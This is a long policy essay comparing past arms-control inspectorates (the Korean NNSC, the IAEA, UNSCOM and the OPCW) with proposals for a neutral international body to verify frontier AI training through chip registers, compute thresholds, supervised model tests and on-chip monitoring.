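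According to Zala and colleagues, North Korea allowed no investigation of its ports after February 1954. *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a June 1956 newspaper comment held by Papers Past, reports that the Swedish member told a UN committee much the same in 1954. But Fritz Real, who led the Swiss delegation in 1956, wrote in his final report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (published in 2023), that teams in the North still checked shipments on the spot, though only those the authorities had announced and with almost no element of surprise. Real thought conditions in the South were worse. The UN Command restricted the teams heavily, mainly to avoid clashes with hostile South Koreans, and offered helicopter flights in place of checks on the ground. He considered this barely compatible with the armistice.

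On 31 May 1956 the American general Robert Gard announced that the UN Command would suspend the commission's work in the South. The allied governments had given their reasons in a note three days earlier, which the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956) reproduces. They accused the other side of bringing in troops and supplies through undeclared points, and the commission's Czechoslovak and Polish members of blocking investigations. Much of this was probably true, but Real observes that most of the evidence against those members dated from before the autumn of 1955. Zala and colleagues add that the United States was considering reinforcing its own troops in Korea, which the commission would have had to record as a violation.

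The Swiss tried to arrange a withdrawal that both sides could accept. Britain pointed out to Washington that the Communist side had agreed to withdraw the teams if they could return when needed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*. Washington refused to let them return while the other side was still in breach. Gard's final letter arrived on the evening of 8 June, and the teams stopped work the next morning. The allied command later told the UN that stopping the teams' work was a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken, as the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* records. A year later the command also declared the limit on new weapons void, and in January 1958 the United States stationed nuclear-armed missiles in South Korea.

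The commission detected very little as an inspectorate, and neither side trusted it, but it was probably more useful politically. Swiss officials believed the armistice would not have happened without it, and after 1956 it remained a channel between the two sides. When North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, the heads of the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations tried to mediate. North Korea expelled the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, after those countries had left the Soviet bloc, apparently because it had valued the delegations only while they were aligned with its side.

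### The IAEA: good accounts and missing sites

The IAEA has a permanent professional staff. Its 35-member Board of Governors appoints the director general, with the approval of the whole membership. The director general appoints the inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government. A state can still turn down particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to remove several of the most experienced.

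Much of the work is bookkeeping. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts at declared sites. For each site they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships out 30 kg and finds 109 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg, which could be measurement error or theft. The IAEA assumes a state would need roughly 8 kg of plutonium for a first bomb, and it plans its inspections to detect a loss of that size in time. Seals and cameras cover the periods between visits.

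These accounts cannot reveal a plant that nobody has declared. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel in the 1980s and correctly reported that nothing was missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium at other sites, and in other buildings at the research centre that housed the reactors. The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June that year, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at a team that was photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment.

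The IAEA needed six years to turn this lesson into new rules. Its Additional Protocol of 1997 requires a state to describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may pick up microscopic particles of enriched uranium. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have accepted it. North Korea never did, and Iran has applied it only for limited periods.

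North Korea shows how little good detection can achieve on its own. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times and had probably made more. American satellite pictures showed two sites that seemed to hold the waste. When the agency asked to see them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the matter to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the known plutonium programme, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

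In 2002, an opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran. Years of inspections, sanctions and talks led to a 2015 agreement that gave the IAEA unusually wide access. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the nuclear limits. Iran then exceeded the limits and cut back access. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, with 19 of 35 members voting in favour. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

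The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran suspended co-operation with the agency in July, and Iranian officials accused it of having prepared the way for the attack. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites. In November 2025 the agency reported that it could no longer account for the material at the bombed sites, and its Board demanded precise information from Iran. Inspectors had known the stockpile's size to within a fraction of a kilogram, but they lost track of it in a few days. An AI inspectorate would have to consider that a government might use its findings to choose targets, or that the inspected state might believe so and refuse access.

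The IAEA has also disappointed powerful members. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States, the agency's largest funder, invaded anyway, and later searches proved him right. This is good evidence that the agency's staff could resist even the member it most depended on for money.

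### UNSCOM: the cost of borrowed intelligence

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 to find and remove Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The UN secretary-general appointed UNSCOM's executive chairman, first the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus and from 1997 the Australian Richard Butler. Governments lent most of the experts and kept paying them. Teams could enter any site without notice and could use helicopters and an American U-2 spy plane. The chairman reported to the Security Council. Economic sanctions would remain until the Council accepted that Iraq had disarmed, a decision any permanent member could block.

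UNSCOM did very well technically. It supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and some 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for making them. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for four years. Inspectors found that Iraq's 1988 imports included about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and that Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. Iraq admitted part of the programme in July 1995 and much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August. AI inspectors might similarly compare the chips a country has bought with the computing work it declares.

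Iraq moved documents and equipment before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM asked governments for intelligence and began to intercept Iraqi security communications. It relied mainly on the United States, Britain and Israel for this. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had also used the operation to spy for its own purposes.

These reports came after the inspectors had left. Iraq had stopped co-operating in stages during 1998. Butler reported this on 15 December, and his staff withdrew hours before American and British bombing began. But the spying made it nearly impossible to send UNSCOM back. Russia, China and France had already lost patience with it, and Iraq could now claim that its old accusations were true. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. They did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

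After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American-led search found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its remaining weapons in 1991 and kept too few records to prove it. The inspectors had achieved more than they knew, but they could not certify that nothing was left. An AI body would find certification even harder, because a developer that says it has deleted a dangerous model can seldom prove that no copy survives.

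### The OPCW: rivals who let inspectors in

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons for every member, including the great powers. The OPCW, which enforces it from The Hague, has 193 member states. Their conference appoints the director-general on the recommendation of a 41-member Executive Council. Inspectors are international civil servants who normally serve at most seven years. They visit declared weapons sites and chemical plants. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, but none has done so. A US law of 1998 lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

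Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States destroyed its last munition in July 2023. Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of the total, and both let inspectors stay at their destruction plants while the plants were operating. For rival powers, this is the most encouraging of the four cases. But destruction took 26 years, and the two owners had largely stopped wanting the weapons, whereas American and Chinese leaders very much want frontier AI.

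The OPCW's independence came under attack early. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and its first director-general, won a second term in 2000 without opposition. He then tried to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was considering war. The United States accused him of bad management and threatened to withhold funding. At a special session in April 2002, the members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the removal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his post back. Inspections continued after the vote, but later directors-general had reason to fear the same treatment.

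Syria divided the members more deeply. It joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people, and under American and Russian pressure it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals within a year. Attacks with chlorine and sarin continued. At first, OPCW fact-finders could say only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN could name those responsible, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation.

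Western states asked the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, to let its staff identify attackers. The members approved this in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. A new OPCW team has since attributed several attacks to Syrian government forces, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Russia rejects these findings and calls the team illegitimate. It has emphasized the objections of two former OPCW inspectors to the handling of the Douma evidence. An inquiry ordered by the director-general concluded that the two had not had access to the later work, but critics did not regard an internal inquiry as independent.

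The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and for years that was nearly all the punishment the organization itself could impose. The government that took power after Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024 has invited inspectors in, and they now suspect there may be more than a hundred undeclared sites. The OPCW's staff had identified attacks with some confidence and doubted Syria's declaration from early on, but they could not find the hidden sites while Assad was in power.

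### Nominees of each side or a professional staff

In Korea, each side picked half of the inspectors. The IAEA and the OPCW have professional staffs who promise to serve only the organisation. UNSCOM had neither arrangement. Its staff worked for the UN, but most came from a few national governments and later returned to them.

Balanced appointment mainly protects a government against a false accusation. No finding can pass without the consent of someone that government chose, and its nominees see everything the other side's nominees see. This protection may persuade a suspicious government to sign, as it did in Korea, but it also protects a guilty one. The rule also pressures honest members to vote as a bloc, as the Swiss discovered.

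The great advantage of a professional staff is that it can reach a finding that one side dislikes. An oath and a salary from the organisation also make it harder for a home government to give an inspector orders. But these protections do not stop a majority of members from dismissing the organisation's head, prevent every leak, or convince a state that has lost the vote. Russia's complaint about Syria is largely that the majority changed the staff's job over its objection.

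An AI body between the United States and China would probably work better with a professional staff and with nominees of both sides as observers. The observers could watch the sampling and add a dissent to a report, but could not block it. In Korea, individual members could file their own reports, but these carried too little weight. Having observers would not make a body effective if its members no longer wanted the truth, but it would leave a record of who disagreed and why.

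### How far the IAEA is a model for AI

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually mean an agency that sets standards, inspects the largest developers and shares the benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defends the idea against three criticisms: that governments do not agree on the danger, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA has failed.

The criticism about software is the most serious. Nuclear accounting works because removing material from a site leaves less of it there. Copying model weights removes nothing, so the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" is zero, and it leaves no particles for inspectors to swab. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues in response that inspectors should monitor training runs, as they monitor uranium enrichment, rather than finished models. The chips needed for training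 are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips are done by only one to three companies.

This is a good answer for new training runs, but it does nothing about models that already exist or about stolen weights, which need far less hardware to run than to create. It also assumes that capable systems will keep needing huge concentrations of chips, and the paper concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken its case.

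AI has no accepted equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals that would begin regulation at anything from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a ten-thousandfold range. Whichever threshold governments chose would have to fall as algorithms improved. Inspectors who tested models directly would not be much better off, because current tests cannot certify a system as safe, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, which the paper cites. Unlike plutonium measurements, these tests have no known margin of error, and two competent teams can disagree about what the same model can do.

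*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* responds to the lack of agreement about the danger by arguing that testing will supply the evidence. It may, but North Korea's samples were evidence too, and the Security Council did little with them. The charge that the IAEA has failed seems too harsh. The agency missed Iraq's hidden programme under rules that did not let it look, caught North Korea within months of arriving, and measured Iran's stockpile accurately until the bombing. The paper also notes that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and were expanded later. That expansion took decades, and inspectors of frontier AI may not have that long.

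The comparison between nuclear and AI inspection is weakest on who gets inspected. The IAEA's full system applies to countries that have promised not to build a bomb. The five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) accept inspection only at civilian sites that they volunteer, and the agency visits just a few of these. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and open only some of their facilities. In AI, the states that most need checking are the leaders, the United States and China, which correspond to the nuclear powers that the IAEA mostly leaves alone.

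In 2026 Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, acknowledged that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories, but argued that a nuclear agency looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. He believes the rivals agreed to it because they preferred being able to see what each other was doing. However, the agency they created inspected other countries and did not give the superpowers a view of each other. They watched each other's weapons with satellites and, much later, under treaties of their own.

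His practical proposal is more modest: a small UN unit that AI companies would voluntarily allow to test their models, as they already do in Britain and the United States. That could give other countries information they now lack, but it would not find a training run that a government wanted to hide, the kind of failure exposed in Iraq in 1991. The OPCW's years at the Russian and American destruction plants are a closer precedent for inspecting the leading powers than anything the IAEA has done. The IAEA is still the most useful model for the technical work, particularly its practice of checking declarations against independent physical evidence.

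## Setting the mandate of a neutral verification body

The IAEA missed Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s largely because its rules limited inspectors to sites Iraq had declared. The founders of an AI verification body could repeat this mistake when they draft its mandate. They must decide which claims the body checks, how it checks them, how much its inspectors may see, and who can change the limits later. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a low limit on training requires far more intrusive inspection than a high one.

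### Which claims to check

A government or company could make any of these claims, and a mandate could cover one or all of them:

- No training run above an agreed size took place.
- A model passed agreed tests.
- The chips are where their owner declared them.
- The developer reported a serious incident.

Most proposals centre on the size of training runs, because compute requires physical hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief lists the amount of compute and its allocation to training among the things a verifier could check now or soon. But a claim that no training run exceeds a given size covers the whole country, so one large run at an undeclared site makes it false. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore divides the work into three tasks: watching the chips in monitored facilities, following new chips from the factory into those facilities,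 and finding existing chips outside them. It compares eight proposals and finds that they give most attention to monitored facilities. Two of the eight contain no method for finding hidden facilities.

Tests come closer than compute to measuring what governments worry about, since compute only roughly predicts what a model can do. But test results are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of test questions can alter scores considerably. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who notes that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help someone make a bioweapon, but a model that answers them well isn't necessarily dangerous. A careful mandate would avoid the word "safe" and have the body certify only that a model scored below a stated level on a stated test.

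The location of chips is the easiest claim to check, because an inspector can visit the site. Checking the claim about training runs depends on knowing where the chips are, although their location doesn't show what they compute.

The body can check incident reports without access to chips or models. It can confirm that a report arrived on time and agrees with the developer's logs and employees' accounts. It cannot show that the developer left nothing out, so protection for whistleblowers matters a good deal. Scholefield and colleagues want to require companies to report harm and give citizens a way to do so, partly because such reports could build support for stricter rules. Handling incident reports seems a sensible early task for a new body, although they provide evidence only after something has gone wrong.

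### Chip registers

A register records each AI chip's path from the factory to the place where it runs. The manufacturer gives every chip a unique identity, each seller reports each transfer, and the final owner declares the site. Inspectors then pick entries at random and look for those chips. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a basic register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This looks practical now for new chips because so few factories can make them.

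Random checks need fewer visits than one might expect. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n records at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 1 percent of the records are false. Inspectors who check 300 records have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one, since the chance of finding none is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The size of the register hardly affects this chance, provided it is much larger than the sample.

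The rate of false records matters much more. If only 0.1 percent are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. In a register of a million chips, 1 percent is 10,000 chips, enough for a large cluster, so a mandate would probably have to require the bigger sample. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the entries themselves and can recognise a false record.

Sampling a register cannot reveal chips that nobody entered in it. To find those, the body needs satellite pictures, electricity data, sales records and informants. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that writers on this subject use as a unit. They report that Epoch AI, a research group, used public sources to locate facilities holding 15 percent of the world's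 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips. Epoch looked only for large and visible sites, so governments with intelligence services should do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to become unworkable before the other two tasks do. As the limit on training falls, smaller sites matter, and these are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. The problem is smaller if the body tracks every new chip from the factory, because it then has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts.

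### How often inspectors need to visit

The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips perform each second. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. In practice the chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of that speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

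A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

An inspector who visited once a year on a known date would almost never see a four-week training run in progress. An inspector who visited once a year on a random date would have about an 8 percent chance of seeing it. Inspectors would have to visit at least every four weeks to be sure of catching it, and a cluster ten times larger would finish the same run in under three days.

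Lower limits leave even less time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a figure the example cluster would reach in about seven hours. The draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, therefore calls for continuous monitoring at every declared site, at first with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips.

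Occasional visits can still be useful for checking things other than the run itself, such as whether cameras, seals and meters have worked without interruption since the last visit. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants and has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world.

### Records of training runs

Records can show what happened between visits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company that rents out the computers gives the developer access only after confirming that the notification exists. The Board considers this system technically feasible, and it would apply only to large training runs at first.

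Cloud companies already hold much of the evidence, because their billing records show the type of chips each customer used, the hours, the power and the network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by readiness and classes these records as usable now. Researchers have also trained software to use such data to distinguish AI training from other computing work, and it was right 95 percent of the time across ten kinds of model. Those customers co-operated, however, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who did not. Nor has any published study given the rate of false alarms for detecting training from electricity use alone. An inspectorate should therefore treat a detection by either method as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a violation.

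Inspectors can test whether a record is true by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. A more ambitious method, proof of training, would use cryptography to show that a particular computation produced a particular model. Ansari places it among the least mature methods.

Rivals may also distrust the equipment that makes the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method yields raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need other methods to establish what the chips computed. The paper does not address undeclared computers.

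### Supervised tests

In a supervised test, the parties first agree on the questions, the conditions and the score that counts as a pass. The developer then provides access to the model, the examiners run the test, and both sides receive the score. Public institutes already do this, as when the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 with the companies' consent.

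Some tests only require the examiner to question the model as an ordinary user would, while others require access to its weights or permission to train it further. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to leave simple, low-risk tests to private auditors and reserve deeper ones for public examiners with security clearance. One government may not recognize another's clearance, so an international body would need a vetting system that several governments accept.

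A test result is of little use unless everyone knows which model was tested. During the test, the body can record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the model's weights, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the weights. But further training changes it, so the mandate has to specify how much a model can change before it needs a new test.

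### Hardware that reports on its own use

The most attractive long-term method is a chip that counts its own operations and reports the total in a form its owner cannot alter. The H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but its designers meant them for finding faults, not for providing evidence to a foreign government. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari found no working prototype in the literature.

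Experts disagree widely about whether verification will work between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and colleagues are fairly optimistic that engineers could fit secure mechanisms to existing chips in one to two years, once the mechanisms exist and the body knows where the chips are.

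In the meantime, operators could attach meters to the outside of existing machines. The Board describes power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and send their readings to a remote inspector. The readings could show how hard the chips were working and how much data passed between them, but not what they computed. Training with current methods needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so these readings may often be enough to tell the two apart.

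Chips could also help confirm their own location. In the method that Belfield considers best developed, a server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close to the server.

No device is likely to resist a determined state forever. Ansari argues that the right standard is equipment that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. That seems reasonable for a body that reports to governments, because they can ask about a broken seal. Revealing tampering would not be enough if the hardware had to stop a forbidden run without human help.

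The body could introduce these methods in order of readiness. It can begin now with declarations, registers, billing records, inspections and simple tests. External meters could follow, while proof of training and on-chip counting are still at the research stage. Ansari notes that the methods a treaty between rivals most needs are the least mature, so inspectors could not fulfil a mandate that relied on them from the first day.

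### Checking without taking secrets

Inspectors gain confidence by seeing more, but they could leak anything they see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts, such as where computers are and how powerful they are, may reveal strategic information. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Belfield writes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets.

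The usual answer is to give inspectors agreed results and keep the model weights and code from them. Recent AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which makes this possible for some tests:

1. The developer and the examiner both review the program that will run the test.
2. The developer supplies the model and the examiner supplies the questions, each in encrypted form.
3. The program runs in a protected part of the chip, where neither side can read the other's material.
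4. Only the final score comes out.

The Board says this can already support some checks but probably would not keep the material safe from every state. For the most sensitive work, it suggests neutral, jointly guarded data centres.

Inspectors can also limit what they see on site. Belfield suggests that they look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, and only to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Inspectors could also send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the inspector learns nothing about what it is computing.

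The MIRI draft goes much further. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show the staff of a joint technical body all the training code and data. The staff would work under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and could not take data or storage devices away. But the technical body could also demand copies of the model during training and at the end. The danger is limited because the draft bans the larger runs that would produce the most valuable models. Under a mandate that permitted frontier training, the same clause would let the technical body collect copies of its members' best models.

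Inspectors who see only agreed results cannot notice what nobody thought to ask about. UNSCOM's staff could follow up odd figures in Iraq's import records, but an inspector who receives only a "yes" or a "no" has no such leads. A mandate could address this by keeping routine checks limited and giving inspectors the right to look more closely, under tighter supervision, when a result does not make sense. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for military and intelligence sites, where they would rely more on automatic equipment and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They concede that different rules for different sites might make the agreement less viable.

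A neutral operator eases the trade-off between secrecy and confidence. The United States may refuse to let a Chinese official see a training log but allow an inspector from a third country to see it, so verification can provide more confidence with the same amount of secrecy.

But someone outside the country has still seen the log. One of the operator's staff may pass it on, willingly or under pressure, and an intruder who broke into the operator's computers could get every member's secrets at once. UNSCOM's experience shows how much damage even one such case can do. The inspected country therefore has to trust the neutral operator to keep its secrets. The rival has to trust that the operator looked properly, because it gets only a "yes" and doesn't see the evidence.

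### Who sets the thresholds and how they change

Any compute threshold goes out of date. Developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold soon covers many ordinary models as well as the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

The two approaches diverge quickly. Over the past decade, the compute used to train frontier models has grown fourfold each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If both trends continue, a treaty limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^27 after two years to cover only the largest runs. To hold capability constant, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25, which is 144 times lower. A mandate that only assigns experts to update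 the limit leaves out the most important decision, because experts cannot know whether to raise or lower it until governments have decided its purpose.

Proposals also differ on how often to revise. According to Scholefield and colleagues, one proposal has the member states meet at least once a year in Geneva, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler favour changes as often as every couple of months. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and allows it to be updated, but Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for automatic updates.

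Technical staff can react faster than governments, but governments are unlikely to hand over a decision that could stop their own companies. The MIRI draft would give both a role. The head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, agreed to keep it. Either country could therefore end an emergency limit by withholding its consent.

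Drafters could reverse that default, so that a change proposed by the technical staff stayed in force unless the members agreed to cancel it. That would protect the limits better but make a suspicious government less willing to sign. A compromise might let the staff move the threshold within a fixed range each year and require the members' consent for anything larger. One country may have more chips and another better algorithms, so almost any change will hurt one of them more. Under any procedure, the staff would therefore need to publish their reasons and apply the new threshold to everyone on the same day.

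### Three mandates compared

| | MIRI draft agreement | International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Make frontier development safe and share its benefits | Oversee large models and pause dangerous ones |
| Training threshold | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22 | About 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | No figure; safety institutes decide |
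| Chips | Every cluster above 16 H100s in a declared site | Register of the most advanced chips, with random audits | Reports of sales, purchases and cloud use |
| Tests of models | Monitoring during approved runs | National institutes first, common standards later | Public institutes, at intervals during development |
| Inspectors | American and Chinese, on site | The agency's auditors, in the last phase | National or possibly international |
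| Who changes the threshold | Technical body, with an American and a Chinese veto | Governments, helped by summits and institutes | Safety institutes |
| China | Founding member | Probably outside | Essential member |

The MIRI draft is by far the strictest. It is meant to prevent *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which it says could take decades. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the limit. Existing models could stay in use but could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

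Countries would have 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100s into declared sites and send the technical body a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it started. If the technical body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

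Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because few individuals own that many (together they cost about $500,000 in 2025) and because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Missing a few clusters of 16 would probably do little harm. Missing a mid-sized site is more worrying, because 1,000 chips at the rate in the earlier example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. The draft therefore depends heavily on intelligence work and whistleblowers as well as on its inspectors.

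The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, since better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on compute. This ban may be the hardest part to verify. The proposal suggests interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to check this kind of restriction and warns that others could misuse them. A neutral body that monitored individual scientists would need very strong safeguards, and it might lose the scientific support it depends on.

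Belfield starts from what governments already do. National safety institutes would test new models and compare methods, and the AI summits would turn common practice into international standards. The agency would then check whether companies had published what they promised, try out remote monitoring, and finally send auditors into data centres. The separate Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a chip register, add random audits and records of who is responsible for each chip, and then require security features in the chips. In its last phase, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that followed the agency's standards.

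This gradual approach is easier to begin, and its inspections take the least information, but it is less suited to a neutral body. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could be impartial among its members, but it could not assure China about American companies or the United States about Chinese ones. China would probably see the agency as part of the policy that denies it chips.

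The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues relies mainly on tests. Developers above the threshold would accept tests of their models during training and audits of their security and management. If the safety institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would make no exception for an international laboratory. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute those customers used.

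This design stops only models that look dangerous, but it relies heavily on a test result that nobody can yet treat as a certificate of safety. The institutes are national bodies, and each may be able to carry out the deepest tests only on models from its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its results. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. A neutral body could help by observing the tests or repeating some of them. Scholefield and colleagues make the related suggestion that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

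None of the three seems right as it stands for a neutral body that permits frontier development. The MIRI draft has the most complete rules for chips and inspections, and most of them would work with a higher threshold. Belfield's limits on what inspectors see would make those rules easier to accept. The mandate could include tests as evidence for governments to weigh, and give the tests more force if the methods improve.

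### Direct inspection by the rivals themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union verified the INF and START I treaties without a third party. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, each country's inspectors could visit the other's sites for 13 years. At certain former missile factories, they constantly watched the gates, where they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and sometimes x-ray them, but they did not go inside the plant. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The two sides also gave each other almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

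Direct inspection has advantages when only two powers matter and both can do the work. Each government relies on its own experts, so it does not have to trust anyone else's findings. Each can also close its sites to the other if the other stops co-operating. The arrangement needs no new organisation. The MIRI draft borrows from it by requiring both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each large run, with the joint technical body in a supporting role.

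Inspection by rivals works less well when secrets are easy to carry away. Inspectors could monitor missiles from the gate because missiles are large and leave on lorries. Scher and colleagues think that power, heat and network traffic would give some clues from outside a data centre, but that reasonable assurance would need equipment or people inside. A rival's inspector beside the machines would be a much greater worry than one at the fence. If the parties cannot solve that problem with meters and sealed equipment, a neutral inspector is probably the better choice.

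The case for a common body over mutual inspection also grows stronger with the number of countries. Two powers need two teams of inspectors, but ten countries inspecting one another would make 90 pairings of inspector and host, and the smaller countries would lack the experts. A common body could do the same work with one team. Other governments could also use its findings, whereas two rivals inspecting each other would have no duty to share theirs.

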